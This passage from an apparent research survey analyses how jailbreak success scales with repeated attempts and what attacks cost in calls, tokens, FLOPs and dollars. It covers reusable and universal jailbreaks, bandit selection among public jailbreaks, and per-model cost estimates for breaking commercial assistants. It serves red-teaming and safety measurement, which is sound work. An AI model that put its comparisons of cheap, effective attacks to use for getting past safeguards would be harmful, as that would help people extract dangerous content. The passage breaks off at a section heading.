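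The gap between A and B becomes enormous when measured by the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. Under the approximate formula, A would need about 6,600 attempts per request to reach 95%, and B about a trillion. Feng and colleagues state at one point that risk grows rapidly with N when α is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

They measured a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for requests, beat random text variants on the first attempt, but the variants were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the variants had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%. The fitted distributions resemble the invented ones, with α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 for the variants and α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 for ADV-LLM.

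The order of the two attacks may not hold under other test conditions. ADV-LLM had trained on the predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B, and against Llama-3.1-8B its α was 1.44 and it succeeded on every request within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues treat α and β as specific to a combination of attack, target, judge and set of requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also found that two attacks swapped ranks when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

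Some of the measured rise in success over repeated attempts can come from the judge's mistakes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* repeated unmodified requests and got an apparent success rate of 100% when it counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 50% when a language-model judge graded the content and 42% in an informal manual review. The paper does not establish how much of the growth comes from harmful answers that the model usually suppresses and how much from incoherent replies that the judge wrongly accepts. The manual figure suggests that a good part of it comes from harmful answers.

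### Power law, exponential or neither

The forecasts above reach about ten times beyond the data. Over longer ranges, the result depends on the hardest requests, and researchers disagree about those.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report two kinds of growth. When they sampled replies to plain harmful requests, the share of requests still unbroken fell as a power of the number of attempts. When they added adversarial text from GCG or from AutoDAN, another automated attack, the failures fell much faster, with an extra exponential factor:

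1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN).

C is a constant, ν is the power-law exponent and μ is the rate of the exponential part. If μ is 0.01, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 10 attempts, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.0001 after 1,000. Growth can therefore look like a power law at first but deviate from one later.

Halder and colleagues start their derivation from the largest chance of a safe reply that any request can have. If some requests come arbitrarily close to being perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful reply, μ is positive and the exponential eventually dominates. A μ of 0.01 corresponds to a minimum chance of about 1% per attempt. They also assume that the number of requests near the largest chance of a safe reply follows a power law, which is where ν comes from.

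They attribute the minimum to the attack. In their theoretical model, a reply belongs to one of many clusters, some of them unsafe, and the adversarial text shifts probability towards the unsafe clusters. Only a weak shift leaves some requests almost perfectly safe. This fits their results under attack, where the curve for a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a straight line, while the curve for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell away from one.

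*Escaping Alignment* disputes both the power law and this reading of the exponential. It borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a system has to cross barriers of random height to move from one state to another. In the paper's version, each request has a fixed barrier against a harmful reply, each random variant of the request adds a barrier of random height, and the chance of success falls exponentially with the total height. Averaging that chance over the variants gives each request a success probability p and an effective barrier E = −log p. The model implies that E roughly follows a bell curve across requests.

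The chances p then follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer requests with p extremely close to zero than any power law. As a result, the exponent keeps rising, roughly in proportion to log N. With an exponent of 0.1, making ten times as many attempts removes about a fifth of the remaining failures, while with an exponent of 2 it removes 99%. In measurements on small Qwen models, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

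*Escaping Alignment* gives a simpler explanation for the exponential. A test set is finite, so it has a hardest request. After enough attempts to break all the others, the remaining failures come from that request alone, and they shrink exponentially, as they do for any single request. If each attempt has probability p_min of breaking the hardest of P requests, the share still unbroken after a large number of attempts N is close to (1 − p_min)^N / P.

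The paper tested this by drawing random subsets of its 400 requests. Each subset followed the common curve until its hardest request dominated the result, which took more attempts in larger subsets. This is good evidence for these data, but the requests came from AdvBench, and most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a black-box attacker can't do. A separate check that changed characters in the prompt, as Best-of-N does, supported the same structure.

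The log-normal model also made better long-range forecasts than SABER's Beta distribution. Both used data from up to 100 variants to predict the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 variants. On the two Qwen models, the log-normal model's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for the Beta distribution. But on the smaller Qwen model, both were equally accurate up to about 300 variants. By then fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests remained unbroken, which is less than half a request in a set of 400.

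The comparison is more convincing under stricter labels, where up to 43 of the 400 requests remained unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The trap model still had the smaller error, and it also did better on requests it hadn't been fitted to. With one reply per variant, its curve depends almost entirely on the mean and spread of the barriers, and the Beta distribution also has two parameters, so extra parameters don't explain the trap model's advantage.

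All three accounts average (1 − p)^N over the requests. They differ in what they assume about the smallest values of p:

| Account | Assumption about the hardest requests | Failures at large N |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Chances reach down to zero, with a power-law density | Fall as N^(−α) |
| Halder and colleagues, strong attack | Every request keeps a minimum chance above zero | Fall as N^(−ν) e^(−μN) |
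| *Escaping Alignment* | Chances reach down to zero, with a log-normal density | Fall ever faster; exponentially only once the hardest request in the set dominates |

### What data would decide

An exponential ending does not by itself support either side. In any finite set without unbreakable requests, some request has the smallest chance of being broken, so the curve must end exponentially if the test runs long enough. A stronger attack raises that smallest chance, so the curve becomes exponential after fewer attempts, which can be early enough for the experiment to show it. This would produce the difference Halder and colleagues saw between plain and attacked requests, whether or not a larger set would have contained harder ones.

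Adding more requests while keeping the attack and target fixed would test whether the change to exponential growth comes from a true minimum chance of success or from the finite set of requests. If there is a true minimum, the change should settle at some number of attempts, N, as the set grows, whereas if the finite set is responsible, it should keep moving to larger N. *Escaping Alignment* found that it moved this way for random noise. Running the same test with the GCG and AutoDAN text that Halder and colleagues used would address their claim directly.

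A power law and a log-normal distribution are harder to tell apart, because they differ most where data are scarcest. Kazdan and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request, so they couldn't measure success chances below 1 in 10,000. If the chances followed Beta(0.4, 4), only about 8 of 159 requests would fall below that level, too few to show the shape of the distribution. Testing thousands of requests would help, as would making more attempts at the hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues propose doing the latter by always making the next attempt at a request with the fewest successes so far.

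The labels matter at least as much. A judge that wrongly counts 1 in 1,000 refusals as a success gives every request an apparent success rate of at least 0.1% per attempt, so it would create an exponential ending even for a perfectly safe model. In *Escaping Alignment*, the exponential ending began at around 100 attempts on the smaller Qwen model under the more lenient judge. Under the stricter judge, it had not begun by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted model predicted that it would begin at about 20,000. Human reviewers would therefore have to check the late successes before attributing an exponential ending to the target model.

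Some requests may be unbreakable by a given attack, for example because a filter blocks every variant. Feng and colleagues allow for this by multiplying their formula by 1 − π, where π is the share of unbreakable requests. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. Hughes and colleagues suggested that repeated sampling might eventually break any request, but 10,000 failures are too few to tell whether the chance of success per attempt is zero or one in a million.

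These differences barely affect a forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000, but Kazdan and colleagues note that frontier companies need to predict several orders of magnitude beyond 10,000 attempts. Suppose that 10% of requests remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. With a constant exponent of 0.4, about 0.6% would remain after a million. With a minimum chance of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, practically none would. If those requests were unbreakable, all 10% would remain.

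## Counting the cost of one attack in calls, tokens and computation

In the previous section's growth curves, every attempt counts the same, however much work it takes. Attempts do take roughly equal work in repeated sampling, where each one is another variant of the same request. Other attacks require much more work per attempt, often on a machine that the provider never sees. Researchers have measured this work in calls, tokens, arithmetic operations, money and time, and an attack can rank low on one of these measures but high on another.

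### Calls to the target, the attacker model and the judge

He and colleagues use target calls as their main budget because every black-box attack requires them and anyone can count them, even on a closed model. Providers also limit and record them. But one target call may process a hundred tokens or ten thousand, and the count leaves out whatever the attacker did before sending the prompt. He and colleagues acknowledge that the count misses token use, providers' prices and the human work of writing templates.

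Attacker calls are private, and someone who runs an open-weight attacker model on their own computer can make as many as the hardware allows, without a quota or the risk of losing an account. An attacker call also yields less information than a target call, because it only produces another candidate prompt, while a target call shows how the target responds. There is therefore no fixed rate for converting one into the other. To reach 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call and about 17 attacker calls per request, while PAIR needed up to 13 target calls and about 7 attacker calls. Their totals are similar, but PAIR sends far more traffic to the provider.

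An attacker can replace calls to the target with calls to a local model only to the extent that the local model can distinguish good prompts from bad ones without querying the target. TAP's pruning step depends on this ability to discard weak prompts before they reach the target.

Judge calls are the easiest to miscount because judges do two jobs. Some attacks need a judge to steer the search or decide when to stop, and those calls count toward the attack's total. A study also needs a judge to grade the replies, which adds nothing to that total. Often the same model does both. The counts reported by He and colleagues leave out both kinds of judge call, along with calls to filters that check prompts before they are sent. This understates the total for ReNeLLM, which runs such a filter after every rewrite and so makes about as many filter calls as its 17 or so attacker calls.

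### Splitting a fixed number of tokens

Counting tokens distinguishes long calls from short ones, which can change the best way to run an attack. In repeated sampling, the attacker can request several replies to each variant. *Escaping Alignment* finds that one reply per variant is best if each reply counts as much as a new variant. Requesting several replies per variant can be more efficient in computation, because the target processes the prompt only once.

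Suppose that prompts are 300 tokens long and replies 100. A hundred variants with one reply each take 40,000 tokens, while 25 variants with four replies each take 17,500. Both count as 100 target calls. According to the paper's trap model, success on hard requests depends almost entirely on the total number of replies when each variant gets only a few, so using 25 variants would lower the success rate on those requests only slightly.

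Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, studied a different way to divide a token budget. Their attack pads the request with harmless text, and on some models each attempt is more likely to succeed when the prompt is longer. Longer prompts leave room for fewer attempts. With a budget of B tokens, a request of P tokens and L tokens of padding, the attacker can afford

N = B / (P + L)

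attempts. Shah and colleagues set P to 100. They estimated each request's chance of success, p, from 100 runs, calculated 1 − (1 − p)^N and averaged the result over the requests.

At every budget tested, the success rate rose as padding was added, peaked, and then fell. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the peak was at about 1,000 tokens of padding, which allows only nine attempts instead of the 100 possible without padding. With 50,000 tokens, it was at about 10,000 tokens of padding, which allows five attempts instead of 500.

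This comparison probably makes the short prompts look worse than they are. It assumes that the success rate observed in 100 runs is the true chance of success, and the same assumption made the baseline forecasts in Feng and colleagues' tests much too low. The short attempts also appear to repeat the plain request, and Hughes and colleagues found repetition far less effective than random variants.

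The budget also leaves out the work of generating the padding, which Shah and colleagues justify as a one-time job for a small model. It leaves out the tokens in the reply too, which makes long prompts look less efficient relative to short ones. A 250-token reply would raise an unpadded attempt from 100 tokens to 350, but would add only 2.5% to an attempt with 10,000 tokens of padding. The result doesn't hold for every target. On Mistral-7B, padding lowered the success rate from 58% to 54.5%, so an attacker there would do better with short prompts.

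Tokens are a poor unit for adding up the computation used by different models, because a large model uses far more computation per token than a small one.

### Computation in floating-point operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication. A language model uses each of its parameters in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs roughly

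C ≈ 2NL

operations to process L tokens. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this formula to every model that takes part in an attack and add up the results. They report totals in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

They compare three attacks. The first picks at random from eight fixed templates. Each step costs one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge:

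template step = 2 × N_target × L_reply + 2 × N_judge × L_judge.

PAIR adds the cost of the attacker model's rewrite:

PAIR step = template step + 2 × N_attacker × L_attacker.

GCG, which needs the target's weights, serves here as a white-box reference point. At each step it tests 128 candidate prompts and computes one set of gradients, which Ehghaghi and colleagues count as three more passes:

GCG step = 131 × 2 × N_target × L_search + template step.

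L_search is the length of the request plus the added tokens. For a target with 7 billion parameters, a 250-token reply takes 2 × 7 billion × 250, or 3.5 TFLOPs. If PAIR's attacker model also has 7 billion parameters and processes 1,000 tokens, its rewrite adds 14 TFLOPs. GCG's search adds about 183 TFLOPs at 100 tokens per pass. The formulas include the computation the target uses to write its reply but not to read the prompt, so padding a prompt, as Shah and colleagues did, would not increase the total.

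### What Risk Under Pressure found

The study covers ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Four are versions of Tulu3-8B saved after successive stages of training, three are Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and two are Qwen3-4B with and without extra safety training. The tenth, Qwen3-8B, stands in for a closed model in a transfer test. Each attack had up to ten steps for each of HarmBench's 200 standard requests and JailbreakBench's 100 requests. The researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds.

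For each number of steps, they plot the share of requests broken against the average computation used per request. This gives a risk-compute curve. "Compute to 50% risk" is the average computation at the first tested number of steps where at least half the requests have succeeded. It is infinite if the attack never gets that far. On HarmBench, the results in TFLOPs were:

| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
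|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu3-8B, before chat and safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu3-8B, after training on example answers | never | never | 52.4 |
| Tulu3-8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | never | 31.3 | 21.2 |
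| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Templates needed the least computation to reach a 50% success rate on every model, though they were not always the most successful attack overall. On Qwen3-4B, PAIR broke 98% of requests within ten steps and templates broke 86%, but PAIR needed about 1.5 times as much computation to reach 50%. The choice of attack therefore depends on whether an attacker wants a few answers with little computation or nearly all of them.

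The Tulu3 results show that later training can undo some of a model's resistance. After the model was trained on example answers, GCG and PAIR each broke fewer than half the requests. By the end of reinforcement learning, the templates' success rate had risen from 50% to 90% and their cost had halved. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B somewhat raised the cost of PAIR and the templates, but it also raised GCG's success rate from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on natural-language attacks, which look nothing like GCG's output.

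Averages also hide differences between topics. On the safety-trained Qwen3-4B, the compute that template attacks needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold across HarmBench's categories, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least.

In the transfer test, GCG text developed on a small model succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more search on the small model would probably have added little. The paper's results table lists the small model as Qwen2.5-0.5B, but its method description lists Tulu3-8B. The attack's total computation depends on which is correct, because a search step on Tulu3-8B takes 16 times as much as one on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

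The results on JailbreakBench were very similar, and the rankings of the models barely changed, though the two benchmarks overlap. On Qwen2.5-7B, the compute needed to reach 50% risk was 482.0 TFLOPs for GCG, 48.3 for PAIR and 23.2 for templates.

### Checking the totals

The absolute figures are less reliable than the rankings. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to Ehghaghi and colleagues, an average input of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, one verdict would take 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 FLOPs, or 32 TFLOPs. Yet the table lists a total of 8.2 TFLOPs for reaching 50% risk with templates on Qwen2.5-0.5B, even though every attack needs at least one verdict per request.

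The paper's appendix partly explains the gap. The judge received at most the first 1,000 characters of the prompt and 1,500 of the reply, which is around 600 tokens plus its instructions. The totals must still include some of the judge's computation, because ten replies from the 0.5-billion-parameter target would require only about 3 TFLOPs. A judge that processed 500 tokens would require 8 TFLOPs, which fits the smallest totals fairly well.

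This also affects comparisons between attacks. In the example above, PAIR uses five times as much computation as a template attack if the judge is not counted, but only 1.4 times as much with a 2,000-token judge. On small targets, most of the computation measured for the template attack is spent on grading it.

Larger models take more computation to attack partly because they take more computation to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that the computation GCG needed rose twentyfold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, while the computation for templates rose only 2.8-fold, and conclude that size protects mainly against attacks that need a lot of computation. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of GCG's increase would have occurred even if the attack had needed the same number of steps.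 For templates, the total includes a fixed amount of computation for the judge, which hides much of the same increase. The drop in GCG's success rate within ten steps, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence that the larger model was harder to break.

The paper also reports an "average efficiency" for each attack, in risk per TFLOP. Its formula divides the area under the risk-compute curve by the largest average computation, which gives an average risk with no units. The published values must therefore include a further division by computation, so readers cannot reproduce them from the formula alone.

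### Whether prompting is cheaper than search

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also put different kinds of attack on a single FLOPs scale. They fitted each attack's success score with a curve that rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling. Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to score higher with the same computation than attacks that optimise tokens. To find out why, Wang and colleagues started both kinds of attack from the same point and compared their next steps, and the rewrites made more progress. PAIR and templates had a similar advantage over GCG in *Risk Under Pressure*.

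Boreiko and colleagues used the same unit and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On ten open-weight models, a random search over tokens succeeded on an average of 89% of requests, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. The random search also used the least computation.

Differences in what the studies ran explain part of this. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured only the start of GCG's search, stopping after ten steps, or 1,280 candidate prompts per request, whereas a full-length run makes around 256,000 queries. The random search that did so well for Boreiko and colleagues starts from a handwritten template, and FLOP counts don't include the human effort behind it. The search also needs the target's output probabilities.

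Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge an extreme case of this accounting problem. An attacker who looks up ready-made jailbreaks in a table would be counted as using zero FLOPs, however much work went into finding them. A FLOPs total measures the computation in one run of an attack and reflects little of the work needed to develop it.

### FLOPs and closed models

Ehghaghi and colleagues make a reasonable case for counting FLOPs. The count doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware or software, and it puts gradients, rewrites and replies on one scale. They compare it to the work factor in cryptography, the amount of computation needed to break a cipher, and argue that a defence can succeed by making attacks require more computation than realistic attackers can manage. Boreiko and colleagues are more wary of that aim. They chose a filter that takes little computation to run, partly because a defence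 that only makes attacks slow to compute can look more robust than it is.

He et al. object that outsiders can't measure the FLOPs of a closed model, since providers generally don't publish the information needed to calculate them. They add that two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the provider.

An invented example shows how much the missing information matters. Attack R sends 50 random variants, each using 350 tokens with its reply. Attack L sends only 4 prompts, each using 800 tokens with its reply, but first makes 20 calls of 1,500 tokens to an attacker model with 7 billion parameters. Leaving out the judge, their costs are:

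| Unit | Attack R | Attack L |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | 50 | 4 |
| Attacker calls | 0 | 20 |
| Tokens, all models | 17,500 | 33,200 |
| TFLOPs, if the target has 7 billion parameters | 245 | 465 |
| TFLOPs, if the target has 70 billion parameters | 2,450 | 868 |

R uses less computation than L if the target has fewer than about 15 billion parameters, and more if the target is larger. People outside the company therefore need at least a rough idea of the target's size to tell which attack uses less computation. They can compare query counts without knowing the size, and R sends more than twelve times as many queries as L.

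The FLOP total also combines the attacker's computation with the provider's. In a black-box attack, the provider runs the target, so a larger target raises the provider's costs directly and the attacker's only through the price the provider charges. FLOPs are therefore most useful for comparing attacks on open-weight models. For closed models, it is more informative to report calls to the target and calls to the attacker model separately, preferably with token counts.

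### Money and elapsed time

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that ranking attacks by FLOPs also ranks them by monetary cost, because a factor specific to the hardware or contract converts FLOPs into money. This holds only if the same factor applies to the whole attack, so it fails when an attacker pays a provider's retail price for calls to the target model but pays only for electricity to run the attacker model.

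Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and every reply in the example is 250 tokens long. Attack R would then cost about 14 cents per request, and attack L about 1.5 cents plus electricity. Both sums are small enough that, at least for a single request, the provider's quotas and the risk of losing an account would limit an attacker sooner than the bill would.

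Elapsed time matters to an attacker who needs a quick result, but it depends heavily on equipment. BEAST, a token-search attack, normally stops after one minute, so it can search more on a faster processor. Boreiko and colleagues replaced this limit with one that didn't depend on running time. Elapsed time also depends on the attack's structure. Repeated sampling can send all its variants at once if the provider's rate limits permit, while PAIR has to wait for each reply before writing the next prompt.

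Ehghaghi and colleagues give running times on one type of graphics processor. PAIR and the templates each took half an hour to an hour for a pass over 200 requests, or roughly 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took three to ten hours, or roughly one to three minutes per request.

*Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports the average queries, FLOPs and seconds per successful attack. Its method has white-box access and runs many internal passes through the model for each reply it collects, so a query count alone would miss most of the computation. But the averages leave out failed runs. As the earlier ten-request example showed, failures can account for most of the resources an attack uses, so such averages are too low for an attacker who doesn't know in advance which requests will succeed.

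### The strength of the attacker model

None of these units reflects how good the attacker model is. Two models with 7 billion parameters use the same computation per token, but one may write much better attack prompts.

He et al. tested this by replacing Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B as the attacker model and changing nothing else. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's average success rate across five targets rose from 54.4% to 62.6%. Rainbow Teaming, which builds a varied collection of attack prompts, fell from 77.2% to 66.4%, dropping from ahead of TAP to behind it. The largest change was on HarmBench, where AutoDAN rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. Most other attacks on HarmBench changed by no more than about five points, so the choice of attacker model affects some methods much more than others.

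These two models are similar in size and general ability. Experiments with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models covered a much wider range, and showed that the gap in general capability between attacker and target predicts how often attacks on a given target succeed. Attackers with high scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, also tended to succeed more often, which suggests that skill at persuasion matters.

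A measured cost therefore applies to one attacker model at one time. When a better open-weight model appears, an attacker can use it in the same program and may break an existing target more easily with the same number of calls. Conversely, an attacker of fixed ability, including a human, may make less and less progress as target models improve. A provider that tested its model only with an attacker weaker than those now freely available would have underestimated the risk, even if the test allowed many calls.

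## Attacks that can be reused

The costs in the previous section apply to one request at a time. An attacker with many requests may be able to find one attack and use it on all of them, which spreads the cost of finding it. If the search takes S target calls, each use takes u calls and the attacker has K requests, the cost per request is

S/K + u.

Suppose one method uses a search of 10,000 calls to find a prompt that then needs one call per request, while a second method needs no search but takes 20 calls per request. Over K requests, the first method averages 10,000/K + 1 calls per request. That average is 101 when K is 100, about five times the second method's 20, but it falls to 11 when K is 1,000 and to 2 when K is 10,000. The first method takes fewer calls than the second once K exceeds about 526.

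A reusable prompt rarely works on every request, which raises the break-even point. If it works on 75% of them and the second method takes 20 calls per successful answer, the attacker needs about 714 requests before the reusable prompt takes fewer calls per successful answer, counting those used in the search.

### Searches that someone else paid for

Most comparisons count only u, so published templates appear to need almost no queries. This is accurate for an attacker who copies a template from a website, because other people have already done the searching. It becomes misleading once the template stops working and someone has to find a replacement.

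Query counts can also leave out automated searches. AutoDAN-Turbo builds a library of strategies before attacking the test requests. *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks* (Gohil, 2025) notes that AutoDAN-Turbo can make up to 360,000 queries over its warm-up, learning and test stages, although its successful attacks on five Llama models averaged 8.51 queries each. That maximum would come to 900 queries per request if spread over HarmBench's 400 text requests.

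### Learning from earlier requests

PAIR and TAP start from scratch on each request, even if they have just succeeded on a similar one. Gohil's attack, JCB, reuses what worked on earlier requests. It starts with a small set of stories that a language model wrote once. JCB puts a request into one of these stories, changes some of the wording without using an attacker model, and sends the result to the target. The more requests a story has already worked for, the more often JCB picks it for the next one.

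On the five Llama models, JCB's successful attacks took 3.42 target calls on average, compared with 59.18 for TAP and 63.62 for PAIR. These averages exclude failed requests, which were the majority for JCB, whose success rate averaged 26.7% across the five models. Each run could make up to 4,000 calls in total on 400 requests. If the run against Llama-2-7B used all 4,000, it made 27 calls for each of its 148 successes, rather than the reported 4.69. On the same assumption, the figure for Llama-2-70B would be about 80 rather than 2.10. A five-hour time limit may have ended some runs before they reached 4,000 calls. Gohil took the figures for the other attacks from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the attacks.

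A comparison that gives both methods the same total number of calls is more convincing. With 4,000 calls for the whole set of requests, JCB averaged a 26.7% success rate and AutoDAN-Turbo 9.4%. With its full search, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 84.7% on a wider group of models, where JCB reached about 61%. JCB is therefore better for an attacker who can make only a few calls, and AutoDAN-Turbo for one who can run the full search.

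Some of JCB's successful prompts also worked on other models without changes. Those that had broken Llama-2-7B succeeded 54.7% of the time on average across eleven other models, but only 17.6% of the time on GPT-4o. Running the attack directly against Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 8.75% of requests.

### Choosing among known jailbreaks

An attacker who starts from public jailbreaks still has to find out which of them works on the target. Testing n jailbreaks on T requests takes nT calls. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) cut this to about T by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Here each jailbreak is a machine and a harmful reply is a payout. The attacker tries one jailbreak per request and gradually favours the ones that succeed.

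Shukla and colleagues tested 70 jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models. For each model, the learning phase made one target call for each of 9,036 requests, while testing every jailbreak on every request would have taken 632,520 calls. On 1,239 new requests, with one call each, the strongest bandit method beat a random choice among the 70 by 37 percentage points on average. Seeing only one result per request lowered its performance very little. In an experiment where the learning and test requests came from different topics, it averaged 84.6%, compared with 86.2% for a learner that saw all 70 results for every request.

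Including the search, the bandit attack makes about 8.3 calls per request (9,036/1,239 + 1), far fewer than trying up to 70 jailbreaks on each request would take. When the attacker could try five jailbreaks per request, chosen using the learned preferences, the average success rate reached 97%.

The learning phase helps most when a model has unusual weaknesses. On gpt-oss-20b, a jailbreak that was among the strongest on other models succeeded only 6% of the time, while the bandit method reached 49%. The overall averages are less impressive because undisguised requests already succeeded 44% of the time. After Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 strongest jailbreaks, several bandit methods still reached about 50%, only slightly better than using no jailbreak.

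A simpler method with the same budget is to test all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests each and keep the best one. Shukla and colleagues object that the order of the requests can make this method choose badly. They deliberately searched for such an order on Llama-3.1-70B and found one where the method chose a jailbreak with 5.1% success, while a bandit method reached 67.2% on the same order. But a random sample of 129 requests measures a success rate to within about 9 percentage points, so an attacker who shuffled the requests first would probably choose well. Most of the saving over the full test may come from using fewer calls, and only some of it from the bandit method.

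The attacker can also learn on a local model, so that S never appears in the provider's records. Preferences learned on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave 87% success on the 27-billion-parameter version, two percentage points less than preferences learned on the larger model itself. Preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B gave 21% success on the commercial model Grok. Shukla and colleagues call the Grok test preliminary, and its results varied with the model's settings and the time of day.

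### Universal jailbreaks in the FAR.AI tests

The most valuable attack to reuse is a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily an attacker could find universal jailbreaks for the main commercial models. The researchers did the study at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and finished testing in July 2026.

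The researchers started with 67 techniques, such as fictional framings, encodings and fixed follow-up messages, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) put together another 500. They call each finished combination a variant.

The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A variant first had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. Variants that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. A variant counted as universal if its success rate was over 75% in at least one domain.

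| Target model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The red-teamer's choices made a large difference on Grok 4.5, where 77% of the expert variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Both sets succeeded most in the same domains, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new ones. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in either set.

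The counts are probably too low, because three automated judges had to agree on each success. In a comparison with 600 human labels, they missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. With those error rates, a variant would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology the judges missed a third of real successes. Those misses can't have been evenly spread, because even a perfect jailbreak would then have scored only about 67%, yet ten expert variants passed the biology test on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the judges' errors may partly explain why neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology.

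### What the dollar figures measure

Timm and colleagues calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what they spent on each model in the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies that they spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Gohil's query counts, these averages include failed attempts. They exclude the work of collecting the techniques and building the software, so they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

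An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, so the report also estimates the cost of stopping at the first. In outline,

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

The imagined attacker gives each candidate a short test, then runs a longer test of about 100 attempts on those that pass. The estimate adjusts for near-duplicates because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas. If an attempt costs 2 cents and the attacker tries 50 candidates, with an average of 17.5 attempts each, the search costs $17.50, or $35 if the adjustment for duplicates doubles it.

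Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in one chosen domain other than biology costs an estimated $102 to $206, compared with $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the short test raises these estimates to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dollar amounts depend a good deal on the assumed procedure, but Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

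When the search found no working variant, the report gives a lower bound of $14,200 on the average cost of finding one. This bound comes from the "rule of three". If 3 in 1,000 random variants worked, a search of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work. That limit on how common they are sets the minimum average cost, though a lucky attacker could pay less.

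The bound applies only to this pool of techniques and this way of searching. It also can't be used to rank the models that reached it. It is $14,200 for Claude Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, because it reflects how much testing Timm and colleagues did. If no variant works on a model, the true cost of breaking it with this method is infinite.

The tests also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as PAIR and Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues left them out because searching against every live model would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the strongest defences. GPT-5.5, for example, withstood all 1,500 variants, yet the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an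 analysis by the US security think tank CNAS.

A model without a universal jailbreak can still answer some harmful requests. Franco's few confirmed successes against Fable 5 are consistent with the FAR.AI result, because each prompt had to work on only one request.

### How long an attack stays useful

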